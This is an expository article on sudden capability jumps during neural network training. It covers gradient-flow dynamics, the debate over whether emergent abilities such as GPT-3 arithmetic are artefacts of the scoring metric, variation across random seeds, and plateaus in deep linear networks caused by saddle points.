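# Sudden changes in what a neural network does during smooth training

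## How small weight updates can produce a sudden change in behavior

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time, over thousands or millions of steps, so that the network's outputs fit a body of data better. Most of the improvement is gradual, but sometimes a network shows no sign of an ability for most of a training run and then gains it within a short stretch, even though the rule that updates the weights stays the same. Researchers call these events phase transitions or emergence, and have seen them both in networks small enough to solve by hand and in language models with billions of weights.

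An early example is OpenAI's original GPT model of 2018. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes how Radford and colleagues tested whether the model could tell favorable sentences from unfavorable ones by checking whether it gave a higher probability to "very positive" or "very negative" as the continuation. The model was trained only to predict text, not to judge sentiment, yet at some point during training its score on this test jumped. We can't tell from the jump alone whether anything inside the network changed as suddenly.

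### Smooth does not mean steady

Training needs a number that says how badly the network is doing. This is the loss, written $L(w)$ for weights $w$. For a language model it is usually the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word or word fragment that actually came next. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ points in the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and its length says how steep the rise is. Gradient descent steps the other way:

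$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The weight trajectory is the path the weights follow from their random starting values to the end of the run, and checkpoints are copies of the weights that researchers save along the way.

Theorists often replace the steps with continuous motion. Shrink $\eta$ toward zero, take proportionally more steps, and gradient descent becomes gradient flow. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, write it with $\eta$ left in, so that one unit of time matches one training step:

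$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta \nabla L(w)$$

The chain rule then gives the speed at which the loss falls:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \left\langle \nabla L(w), \frac{dw}{dt} \right\rangle = -\eta \,\|\nabla L(w)\|^2$$

The weights can follow a smooth path at an uneven speed, because their speed is proportional to the length of the gradient. The loss falls at a rate proportional to the square of that length. Where the gradient is ten times shorter, the weights move ten times more slowly and the loss falls a hundred times more slowly.

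An uneven pace of learning doesn't by itself produce a jump, because the learning could just keep slowing down. This happens in the simplest case, least squares, where the model's output is a linear function of its weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the error splits into independent components, and that component $i$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda_i t}$, with a rate $\lambda_i$ that depends on the data. A component with $\lambda = 1$ halves in about 0.7 units of time, while one with $\lambda = 0.01$ takes about 69. Even with this hundredfold difference, the loss curve only gets flatter over time.

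For the loss to stall and then fall quickly, the gradient has to grow again along the way. Differentiating its squared length shows when it can:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\nabla L\|^2 = -2\eta\, \nabla L^{\top} H\, \nabla L$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss surface curves. The right-hand side is positive only where the surface curves downward along the direction of the gradient. This never happens in least squares, but it happens in many places on a neural network's loss surface, notably near saddle points, where the gradient is zero although the loss can still fall in some direction. Training slows down when it passes close to a saddle point, then speeds up. The loss curve shows a plateau followed by a drop, even though the update rule has not changed.

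### What counts as abrupt

Behavior depends on the weights through the function that the network computes. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, proved for standard feedforward networks that the map from weights to function is continuous: a small enough change of weights makes only a small change in outputs. Transformers, the architecture of current language models, also consist of continuous operations. Let $p$ be the probability that a network gives to the right answer on some test item. Under gradient flow,

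$$\left|\frac{dp}{dt}\right| \le \eta \,\|\nabla p\|\,\|\nabla L\|$$

The probability of an output can therefore change quickly, either because the loss is steep or because that output is very sensitive to the weights, but it cannot skip from one value to another. An apparent jump is a gradual change when viewed at a fine enough scale.

"Abrupt" can then only refer to timescales. A workable definition is that a transition is abrupt if it takes a small fraction of the training time that came before it. If a score stays flat for 20,000 steps and then climbs in 500, the change is abrupt. If the climb takes another 20,000 steps, it isn't, however high the final score.

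Plots can make a change look more or less sudden than it was. Many published training curves use a logarithmic time axis. On an axis that runs from step 1 to step 100,000, everything after step 10,000 fits in the last fifth, although it makes up 90% of the training, so a slow climb over those 90,000 steps looks abrupt. Sparse checkpoints have a similar effect. If a copy is saved every 1,000 steps, a change that took 900 steps and a change that took ten can both appear as a single segment between neighboring points, and the plot shows only that the change took less than 1,000 steps. Averaging can cause the opposite error. Runs with different seeds (the random numbers that fix the initial weights and sometimes the order of the data) may jump at different times, and their mean will then rise gradually even if every run changed abruptly.

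Continuity also fails in the reverse direction, from behavior to weights. Petersen and colleagues showed that two networks can compute almost the same function even when no two nearby weight settings produce those two functions, so similar behavior is poor evidence of similar internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes cases in which an ability stayed stable through training while the components that implemented it changed. An internal change can therefore be hidden by a flat score, as well as exaggerated by a sudden jump.

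### Finite and noisy steps

Real optimizers take finite steps and usually estimate the gradient from a random batch of the data, so gradient flow only approximates them, and how closely is partly an open question. In the experiments in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), gradient descent with ordinary step sizes stayed close to the flow on simple deep networks. Cohen and colleagues found where the match breaks down on more practical networks, even without batch noise. On a one-dimensional bowl $\tfrac{1}{2}Sx^2$, each step multiplies the weight $x$ by $1 - \eta S$. Once the curvature $S$ exceeds $2/\eta$, that factor drops below $-1$, and $x$ overshoots the minimum by more each time. In one of their runs, an image-classifying transformer with $\eta = 0.01$, the largest curvature reached this threshold of 200 around step 2,900. The weights began to oscillate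 and the loss rose for a while. But training did not diverge, because the oscillation pushes the weights toward flatter regions, which damps the oscillation until the cycle repeats.

Averaging out the oscillation leaves a smooth path, which Cohen and colleagues call the central flow. Along this path the loss never rises, and it falls no faster than $\eta\|\nabla L\|^2$, the rate under gradient flow. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) separates three timescales in an idealized version of this regime: the oscillation from one step to the next, a slower cycle in which the curvature moves above and below the threshold, and a much slower drift that the central flow describes. The derivation is formal but not a proof, and it covers only training on the full data set. Still, it suggests some caution in reading raw loss curves, because a spike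 or dip that lasts a few steps may come only from the two faster timescales. A transition worth explaining should show up in the averaged path.

### Three explanations for a jump

If a score jumps even on a linear time axis with closely spaced checkpoints, one possible explanation is that the score has a threshold. The GPT sentiment test records only which of two continuations is more probable, so the result for a sentence flips when the right continuation goes from slightly less probable than the wrong one to slightly more. Exact-match scoring, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right, works in a similar way. For a threshold to produce a jump in a score averaged over many test items, the items also have to cross it at about the same time. Otherwise, the average will climb gradually.

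Training may also alternate between slow and fast phases. The network may contain the right computation long before the jump, but too weakly to affect its answers, and then strengthen it quickly as the gradient grows. In this case, the output probabilities do change quickly.

Behavior can also change suddenly when a new mechanism forms or replaces an old one. A mechanism, which many researchers call a circuit, is the set of internal components that carries out a computation. Researchers test for a mechanism by intervening on its components. In ablation, they remove a component's output, for instance by setting it to zero, and see what the network can no longer do. In patching, they replace the output with one recorded from another run, input or checkpoint, and see whether the behavior transfers too. Observation alone is weaker evidence, because a component may be active whenever the network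 succeeds without contributing to the success.

These explanations can all be true at once. A new circuit may start to form slowly, finish quickly as the weights leave a saddle point, and look even more sudden because the benchmark only counts right answers. The explanations can also apply more to some abilities than to others in the same run. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) tracks several abilities of models that solve algebra problems from facts in the prompt. The loss dropped sharply as the models learned to copy a relevant fact, first verbatim and then with its two factors swapped. Later abilities, such as recognizing an identity element and ruling out impossible answers, emerged gradually and together. The stages came in the same order across seeds, so that order is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

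Researchers dispute how often each explanation applies. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric accounts for some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also observed sharp changes in continuous scores and in internal representations. They call it an open question which jumps in behavior reflect a real change of mechanism.

### Four questions to put to each case

- **Does the jump survive a continuous metric?** Such a metric varies smoothly with the output probabilities, as the log-probability of the right answer does. If the jump disappears, a threshold in the original score was doing most of the work. One continuous metric may not be enough, however. If the probability of the right answer grows tenfold every 1,000 steps, starting from one in a million, its logarithm rises in a straight line, while the probability itself stays at or below 1% for 4,000 steps and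 then shoots up. Both metrics are continuous, and they give different impressions of the same run.

- **Did an identified component change in the same window?** Answering this takes a specific candidate and measurements at many checkpoints. A match in timing is suggestive, but several components often change at once, so one of them may be a bystander. A failure to find a sharp change is not decisive either. Many components can each grow gradually and still add up to a sharp change in the overall score.

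- **Does intervening on the component move the jump?** Ablating it in the finished network shows that the network needs it at that checkpoint. As Barez and colleagues point out, this does not show that its formation produced the ability. The more informative experiment intervenes during training: suppress the component, or alter the architecture so that it forms more easily, and see whether the jump comes later, comes earlier or never comes. That means training again, which is expensive for large models.

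- **Was there gradual internal change beforehand?** A progress measure is a quantity computed from the network's internals that tracks a mechanism as it forms. If it climbs steadily through a plateau, the jump in behavior is a late sign of slow work. Researchers usually build these measures from the finished mechanism and apply them backward to saved checkpoints, so they can explain a jump without having predicted it. The local learning coefficient, which describes the shape of the loss surface around the current weights, does not require knowing the mechanism in advance.

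An explanation of a network's internals that holds at one checkpoint may fail at a later one, depending on what caused the jump in behavior. If the jump came from a threshold in the score, the earlier explanation may well still hold, but if a new mechanism took over, it describes a computation that the network no longer relies on.

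## Arithmetic in GPT-3 and the effect of the scoring rule

The best-known dispute over sudden abilities began with comparisons between finished models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a plot of score against scale, the score stays near random guessing up to some critical size and then rises well above it.

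One of the main examples was arithmetic in GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2020. The tester puts a few solved problems in the prompt and asks for the answer to a new one. On a mix of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then the score jumped at 13 billion weights. In LaMDA, a Google family of models, the jump came at 68 billion. Only the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, could add and subtract numbers with four or five digits. The pattern was similar on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where models with around 10 billion weights did no better than guessing and models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

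Wei and colleagues thought that the size at which an ability appears can differ between models. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-weight PaLM beat random guessing while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. They also anticipated part of a later objection, writing that exact-match scoring could make many small improvements look like a sudden one. But they considered this explanation incomplete, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tasks and under some metrics that give partial credit.

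Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) developed the objection into a full alternative explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They attribute the sharp and unpredictable jumps mainly to the choice of metric, and secondarily to test sets too small to show what the smaller models can do.

### Ten tokens, all of them right

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that an answer has $L$ tokens and that the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The expected exact-match score is then $p^L$. For a ten-token answer:

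| Chance that a token is right, $p$ | Exact match, $p^{10}$ | Expected wrong tokens, $10(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Most of the improvement in $p$ happens while exact match is still low. The slope of the exact-match score is $Lp^{L-1}$, which is about 0.02 at $p = 0.5$ and 3.9 at $p = 0.9$, so the same small gain in $p$ raises the score about 200 times as much at $p = 0.9$. The number of wrong tokens, however, falls linearly as $p$ rises.

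Small test sets make this worse. A model with $p = 0.5$ gets about one answer in a thousand fully right. On a test of 100 problems, it will score zero about 91% of the time and look on the plot like a model that can't add.

To get a curve against model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that the loss per token follows a power law in the number of weights $N$, namely $(N/c)^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ negative. Since the loss is $-\log p$, this gives

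$$\text{exact match} \approx p^L = \exp\!\left(-L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)$$

Moving the factor $L$ inside the bracket replaces $c$ with $c\,L^{-1/\alpha}$. Under this formula, a longer answer therefore shifts the whole curve toward larger models without making it steeper on a logarithmic size axis. With $\alpha = -1/2$, a model must be 100 times larger to reach the same accuracy on a ten-token answer as on a one-token answer.

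How sudden the rise looks then depends on which model sizes researchers trained. Among the GPT-3 models that the public could query, two that were next to each other in size had 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights, a 26-fold gap. With the same exponent, a score of 1% at the smaller size becomes 41% at the larger one, although the curve between them is smooth.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the assumption of independent errors is false, but they keep it because the resulting curves look like the published ones. If errors tend to fall in the same answers, exact match is higher than $p^L$. In the extreme case, where every answer is entirely right or entirely wrong, exact match equals $p$, and the metric adds no bend to the curve. The calculation therefore explains a jump only to the extent that errors are scattered across answers.

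It also assumes that the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. Testers often take the most probable token instead, so the model gets a token right whenever the correct one ranks first, whether its probability is 0.4 or 0.9. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) addresses this case with a power law for how often the right token is among the model's top $k$ candidates. The chance of getting many tokens right in a row again follows an S-shaped curve, so the argument doesn't depend on random sampling.

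### Three tests of the metric explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the four GPT-3 models they could query, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights. They asked each model to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, the familiar jump appeared for answers of four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to get the right answer. This distance shrank steadily as the models grew.

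They also generated more test problems while still scoring by exact match. Every model, including the smallest, then scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as $p^L$ predicts. This is probably the stronger of the two results, because it keeps the disputed metric and shows that the accuracies measured as zero were in fact small but positive. The evidence that improvement is smooth is weaker, because there are only four models and the largest two are far apart in size.

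The second test was a survey of claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. If emergence is a property of models and tasks, it should show up under every reasonable metric. The survey used an emergence score, which is high when most of the gain from the worst to the best model comes in one step between neighboring sizes. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any possible emergence. In a separate list that Wei had labeled by hand, emergent abilities appeared under only four metrics. Two of these, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

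The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how common those two metrics are. If most tasks use them, most claims will involve them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, so the other metrics had a chance to show a jump and mostly didn't. They also suspect that some jumps are flukes, since tasks, metrics and model families combine in so many ways. (They put the number of combinations near a million, though their own figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families multiply to 88,000.)

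More direct evidence came from LaMDA, whose outputs are public. On some tasks, LaMDA's score jumped under the multiple-choice grade. Those jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

Wei and colleagues had concluded from partial-credit metrics that scoring didn't fully explain the jumps. Two of these metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, measure the overlap between the model's text and a reference text. In simulations, one version of ROUGE dropped steeply when the error rate per token rose only from 0.05 to 0.1. BLEU can give zero to a text that shares no four-token sequence with the reference. So a metric can give partial credit and still be very nonlinear, and a jump in BLEU is weak evidence that $p$ jumped.

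In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported emergence. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the networks were scored instead by the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the score rose sharply for some cutoffs. Transformers that classified handwritten characters also improved smoothly on single images, but appeared to gain an ability suddenly when credit required classifying a whole sequence of images correctly. These demonstrations, along with a third in digit recognition, prove that a metric is enough to create a jump, but they don't show how many of the jumps in language models came about that way.

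### A threshold that continuous metrics did not remove

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give the most direct reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against training loss instead of model size. They tested the three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, at checkpoints throughout training, and the points from all three fell on roughly the same curve. At a given loss, a small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large one trained briefly.

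On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then began to climb. The four were MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. The turning point remained on the two exams when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the right answer and with the Brier score.

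The Brier score did improve before the turning point, but Du and colleagues explain convincingly why this is weaker evidence for the mirage argument than it first seems. On a four-option exam where each letter is equally often right, a model that always puts all its probability on A gets an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), while one that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that the model has stopped being confident for no reason. They therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress, and the models reached such scores only after the loss had passed the threshold.

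They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA result. The published Brier scores appear to have been divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA did better than guessing on the four tasks shown, and the smooth curves mostly reflect smaller models becoming less confidently wrong. This depends on a guess about how the scores were computed, but the test does have a weakness, because a continuous metric can improve smoothly for reasons that have little to do with the ability in question.

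Du and colleagues found a change of slope, though, not necessarily an abrupt transition. Past the threshold, scores climbed gradually as the loss fell. Loss usually falls fast early in training and slowly later, so a rise that looks steep when plotted against loss may be slow in training steps. The threshold value of 2.2 is also specific to this text and this way of splitting it into tokens. It is unclear why such different benchmarks share a threshold. Du and colleagues suggest that the four are simply harder than the rest, but that doesn't explain what the models acquire at that point.

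Schaeffer later found that performance on multiple-choice tests is harder to predict than the first paper implied. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the models' scores tracked training compute, and repeated the measurement after each step in converting raw probabilities to accuracy.

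They started with the log-probability of the right answer among everything the model could have written. On ARC Challenge, a science test, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they kept only the listed options and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Converting to the Brier score changed little, and converting to accuracy lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

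Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It gets the question right if the other three options get 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them gets 0.6. Predicting the score therefore also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options on each question, and these can differ by orders of magnitude between questions where the right answer has the same probability. Errors in these predictions don't cancel out when the scores are averaged.

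Wei and colleagues report a consistent result in their appendix. On three multiple-choice tasks, the log-probabilities of right and wrong options moved together as models grew, then separated at a certain scale, and accuracy rose at that scale. A plot of the right option's log-probability alone would not have shown the separation. For multiple choice, the useful continuous metric therefore measures the gap between right and wrong options, and that gap may itself appear only in quite large models.

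The follow-up also weakens the first paper's suggestion that continuous metrics make scaling easier to forecast, because the Brier score is continuous but not much more predictable on these benchmarks. More detailed inputs may improve forecasts. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that forecasts a model's accuracy from its earlier accuracies and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. Some of the apparent unpredictability probably came from basing forecasts on a single average loss.

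### Same recipe, two outcomes

Most scaling plots show one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on addition with 200 random seeds at each size. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits, written with the digits reversed and with hints marking each digit's position, and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the trained models formed two clusters, one that added the 40-digit numbers well and one that mostly failed, with few models in between.

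A plot with one run per size may therefore show a jump only because the smaller model came from the failing cluster and the larger one from the successful cluster. With other seeds, the same sizes gave a nearly straight line. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose mostly gradually, while the most common score jumped from low to high. The two clusters appeared abruptly once the models had three layers or two attention heads per layer (attention heads move information between positions in the text), at sizes well below those where most runs succeeded.

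Exact match could have created the clusters by pushing every poor run to 0 and every good run toward 1. Zhao and colleagues checked this by taking the highest loss on any single token in each answer and averaging it over the test set. This measure is continuous and has no ceiling, so failures of different severity don't all get the same score. The runs still formed two clusters. This isn't proof, because a steep enough continuous metric can also exaggerate a gap, but it is much harder to explain as a thresholding effect than the accuracy result.

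They found something similar in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights. Training it from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they made 80 versions by randomly resetting its last attention layer and output layer, then trained each one further on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some versions scored near zero on MMLU because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. The others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The versions' losses on MMLU also formed more than one cluster, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster ($p < 0.001$). Their losses on the training text formed one smooth cluster, so the failing versions weren't just worse models in general. The Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights learned the format every time.

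The clusters in this experiment differed mostly in the ability to answer with a valid letter, and little in knowledge of history or law. Some jumps on multiple-choice exams may also come from learning the answer format, in which case the model could have had much of the knowledge before the jump.

A third experiment suggests more about mechanism. Small transformers learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fit both of two rules: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the auxiliary of the main clause. Only the second is correct English. On sentences where the rules give different questions, most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%, which means they consistently followed the wrong rule. Networks that follow different rules presumably compute different things inside, but Zhao and colleagues inferred the rules from outputs and did not trace the computations.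 They also compared finished networks, so their results don't show whether any one network learned its rule suddenly.

### From the curve to the network

The critique shows that a small model that scores zero on exact match may still have part of the ability, and that a jump in exact match alone is not evidence that anything in the model changed suddenly. The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic also seems less surprising than it first looked, because anyone who had scored individual tokens on enough problems would have seen the smaller models improving.

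Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The limitations section of the 2023 paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities are mirages, and explicitly not that language models can't have any. Given the results of Du and Zhao, only the narrower claim is defensible.

Exact match is also a reasonable metric, because someone who needs a sum wants all the digits to be right. A model that goes from 35% to 90% of sums correct has become far more useful, even if $p$ rose only from 0.9 to 0.99. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want. But it is a mistake to treat a sudden gain in usefulness as evidence of a sudden change in the network.

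A smooth curve also doesn't show that the internal change was gradual. A network that gets one digit wrong on average in a five-digit answer might get each digit right 80% of the time, independently, which gives an exact-match score of about 33%. Or it might always get the first four digits right and the fifth wrong, which gives a score of zero. The average edit distance is the same in both cases, but the computations are probably very different. A network could switch from one pattern to the other without any change in average edit distance. Averaging over examples can therefore hide jumps, as averaging over seeds can.

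A plot of GPT-3 scores against model size can jump whether the models learned abruptly or gradually during training. Each point is a separate network with its own random start and its own weight trajectory, and the 175-billion-parameter model did not develop from the 6.7-billion one. Suppose that every model in a family learns addition abruptly, small ones late in training and large ones early. If training always stops after the same number of steps, the small models will still fail at addition and the large ones will do well, so the plot will jump. The plot will also jump if every model learns gradually and exact match exaggerates the differences between them at the end of training.

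Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes performed alike at the same loss, which partly connects the effects of model size and training time. A smaller model might therefore cross the same threshold later in its own training, if it ever reaches that loss. The finding held for a fixed data set and architecture, and it concerns only scores, so two models with equal scores may use different circuits.

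Measurements within single training runs are more relevant to abrupt transitions. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities a model assigns to the grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence. For most of the grammatical rules tested, the margin between the two, which is a continuous measure, grew over the same stretch of training as accuracy did, while the overall training loss fell smoothly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also reports sharp jumps in the probability of the correct token during the training of Pythia, a family of open models. So at least some transitions during training are not produced by right-or-wrong scoring.

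No scoring rule can settle whether emergent abilities involve a new mechanism. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue that an abrupt jump in performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They look instead for a compact circuit, confirmed by intervening on the network, that predicts the behavior without reference to the individual weights. Researchers have begun to collect such evidence for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues cataloged remain untested.

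## Deep linear networks and loss plateaus

Researchers have to search for the components behind an ability in a language model, but in a deep linear network they can work them out from the data before training starts. A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix of weights after another, with no nonlinear step in between. With two layers, it computes $W_2W_1x$. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the second layer changes how the network learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived the full course of training for such networks, including long plateaus followed by fast drops in the loss.

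### The growth of one pattern

The solution assumes whitened inputs, meaning the input coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance one. The network then only has to learn the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate patterns. Each pattern pairs one direction in input space with one direction in output space, and its singular value $s$ measures how strongly the data link the two. In data about animals, one pattern might link the inputs that stand for birds to outputs such as "has wings" and "lays eggs".

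Suppose the first layer carries a pattern with weight $b$ and the second layer with weight $c$. The network reproduces the pattern with strength $a = bc$, and the pattern contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}(s - bc)^2$ to the loss. Under gradient flow, with time scaled so that the learning rate is 1,

$$\frac{db}{dt} = c\,(s - bc), \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = b\,(s - bc)$$

Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so if both are tiny, neither gets anywhere for a while. If they start out equal, they stay equal, and the strength obeys

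$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

where $a_0$ is the strength at the start. As long as $a$ is far below $s$, it grows like $a_0 e^{2st}$. It then levels off at $s$, which gives an S-shaped curve. A network with a single layer would follow $da/dt = s - a$ on the same data. As in any least-squares problem, there would be no plateau. The plateau comes from the extra factor $a$, which is there only because two weights multiply each other.

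The formula gives these times for a strong and a weak pattern:

| Starting strength $a_0$ | Singular value $s$ | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |
| 0.000001 | 4 | 1.63 | 1.90 | 2.17 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 5.81 | 6.91 | 8.01 |

The network learns the strong pattern earlier and faster than the weak one. Cutting the starting strength a thousandfold lengthens the plateau, moving the midpoint of the weak pattern's rise from 3.45 to 6.91 units of time, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes 2.20 units.

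At $a_0 = 0.001$, the weak pattern's jump is hardly abrupt, because the rise takes 2.20 units of time after a wait of 2.35. The wait grows only with the logarithm of $1/a_0$, so for the rise to take a tenth of the wait, $a_0$ would have to be around $10^{-20}$. Adding a third layer makes the jump much more abrupt. If three equal weights multiply to give $a$, then $da/dt = 3a^{4/3}(s - a)$, and the early growth is faster than exponential. With $s = 1$ and $a_0 = 10^{-6}$, the pattern takes about 98 units to reach 10% and only about 2 more to reach 90%.

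The two-layer formula is exact only if the starting weights line up with the patterns, so that each pattern develops independently of the others. Random weights don't line up this way, but in simulations by Saxe and colleagues, networks that started from small random weights stayed reasonably close to the predicted curves.

### From one saddle point to the next

For a single pattern, the point $b = c = 0$ is a saddle point. The loss falls if $b$ and $c$ move away from zero with the same sign, and rises if they take opposite signs. A network with small starting weights begins close to this point, and its distance from it grows exponentially along the downhill direction. With smaller weights, the network starts closer to the saddle and takes longer to leave. It then follows almost the same path, so the rise takes as long as it does with larger weights.

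With the two patterns from the table, gradient flow can stand still at four different functions. The network may have learned neither pattern (loss 8.5), only the weak one (8), only the strong one (0.5), or both (0). The first three are saddle points. From small weights, training leaves the saddle at 8.5, comes close to the one at 0.5, slows down there because the weights for the weak pattern are still tiny, and finally escapes to zero. The loss curve looks like a staircase. (If the data contain many patterns of similar strength, the steps overlap and can blur into a smooth curve.)

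Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, argue that this sequence of saddle, escape and next saddle also explains plateaus in many other networks. Their framework covers any layer that adds up the contributions of similar units:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{H} \phi(x; u_i)\, v_i$$

The weights $u_i$ determine what unit $i$ responds to, and $v_i$ determines what it adds to the output. A unit can be a neuron, an attention head, or a convolutional kernel, which is a small filter that the network slides across an image. Zhang and colleagues measure a function's complexity by the smallest number of units that can compute it, which they call the effective width.

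### Narrow networks inside wide ones

The argument starts with the location of the saddle points. When a network with one unit has been trained until it can't improve, its gradient is zero. A network with two units can compute the same function. One way to build it is to copy the unit and split its output weight, for example with 70% going to the original and 30% to the copy. Another is to add a unit whose weights are all zero, if such a unit outputs nothing. Zhang and colleagues prove that the larger network's gradient is also zero, because each part of it is either zero or proportional to a gradient in the smaller network.

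The one-unit solution is therefore a fixed point of the two-unit network, where gradient flow stops, even though two units could usually fit the data better. Repeating the construction embeds the solutions of every narrower network in the wide one. In deep linear networks, these embedded solutions are always saddle points as long as the wider network could do better, and in other architectures they are saddle points under mild conditions. Fukumizu and Amari discovered the copied-unit and zero-unit constructions in 2000. Zhang and colleagues add others for units whose output scales with their weights. In their experiments, training visited saddles with zero units, rescaled copies or linear mixtures of units, but never those with plain copies.

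The next step is to find paths between the saddles. Two units with exactly the same weights receive the same gradient, so they stay identical for the rest of training. A unit that outputs nothing and has zero output weights also stays at zero. Such conditions define invariant manifolds, surfaces in weight space that gradient flow never leaves once on them. On an invariant manifold, a wide network acts like a narrow one. For example, a network with 98 of its 100 units at zero can compute only what two units can, throughout training.

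This gives a route from each saddle to a more complex one. If a network is at a saddle of effective width one and a small change to its weights makes exactly one more unit active, it moves onto the manifold of effective width two. It stays there until it reaches a fixed point, which is the best solution it can find with two units, or at least a point where it stops improving. If the task needs three units, this fixed point is typically another saddle.

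In practice, a network starts from random weights, which almost surely don't lie on any invariant manifold, so something has to bring it close to one. Zhang and colleagues identify two processes that can do this, both by making some weights grow much faster than others.

### Head starts from the data and from the initial weights

In linear networks, the difference in growth rates comes from the data. Near zero, the weights along a pattern with singular value $s$ grow like $e^{st}$, and their product grows like $e^{2st}$. Suppose the starting weights have a typical size of $\epsilon$, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the two largest singular values. Zhang and colleagues prove for the simplified early equations that when the weights along the strongest pattern reach a size of around 1, everything else has a size of around $\epsilon^{1 - s_2/s_1}$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is about 0.006 for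 singular values of 4 and 1, but about 0.18 for 4 and 3, which is poor separation. When the separation is good, all units line up with the strongest pattern, and the network behaves as if it had one unit. This also explains why the 2013 solution's assumption of aligned weights works fairly well when the starting weights are small and random.

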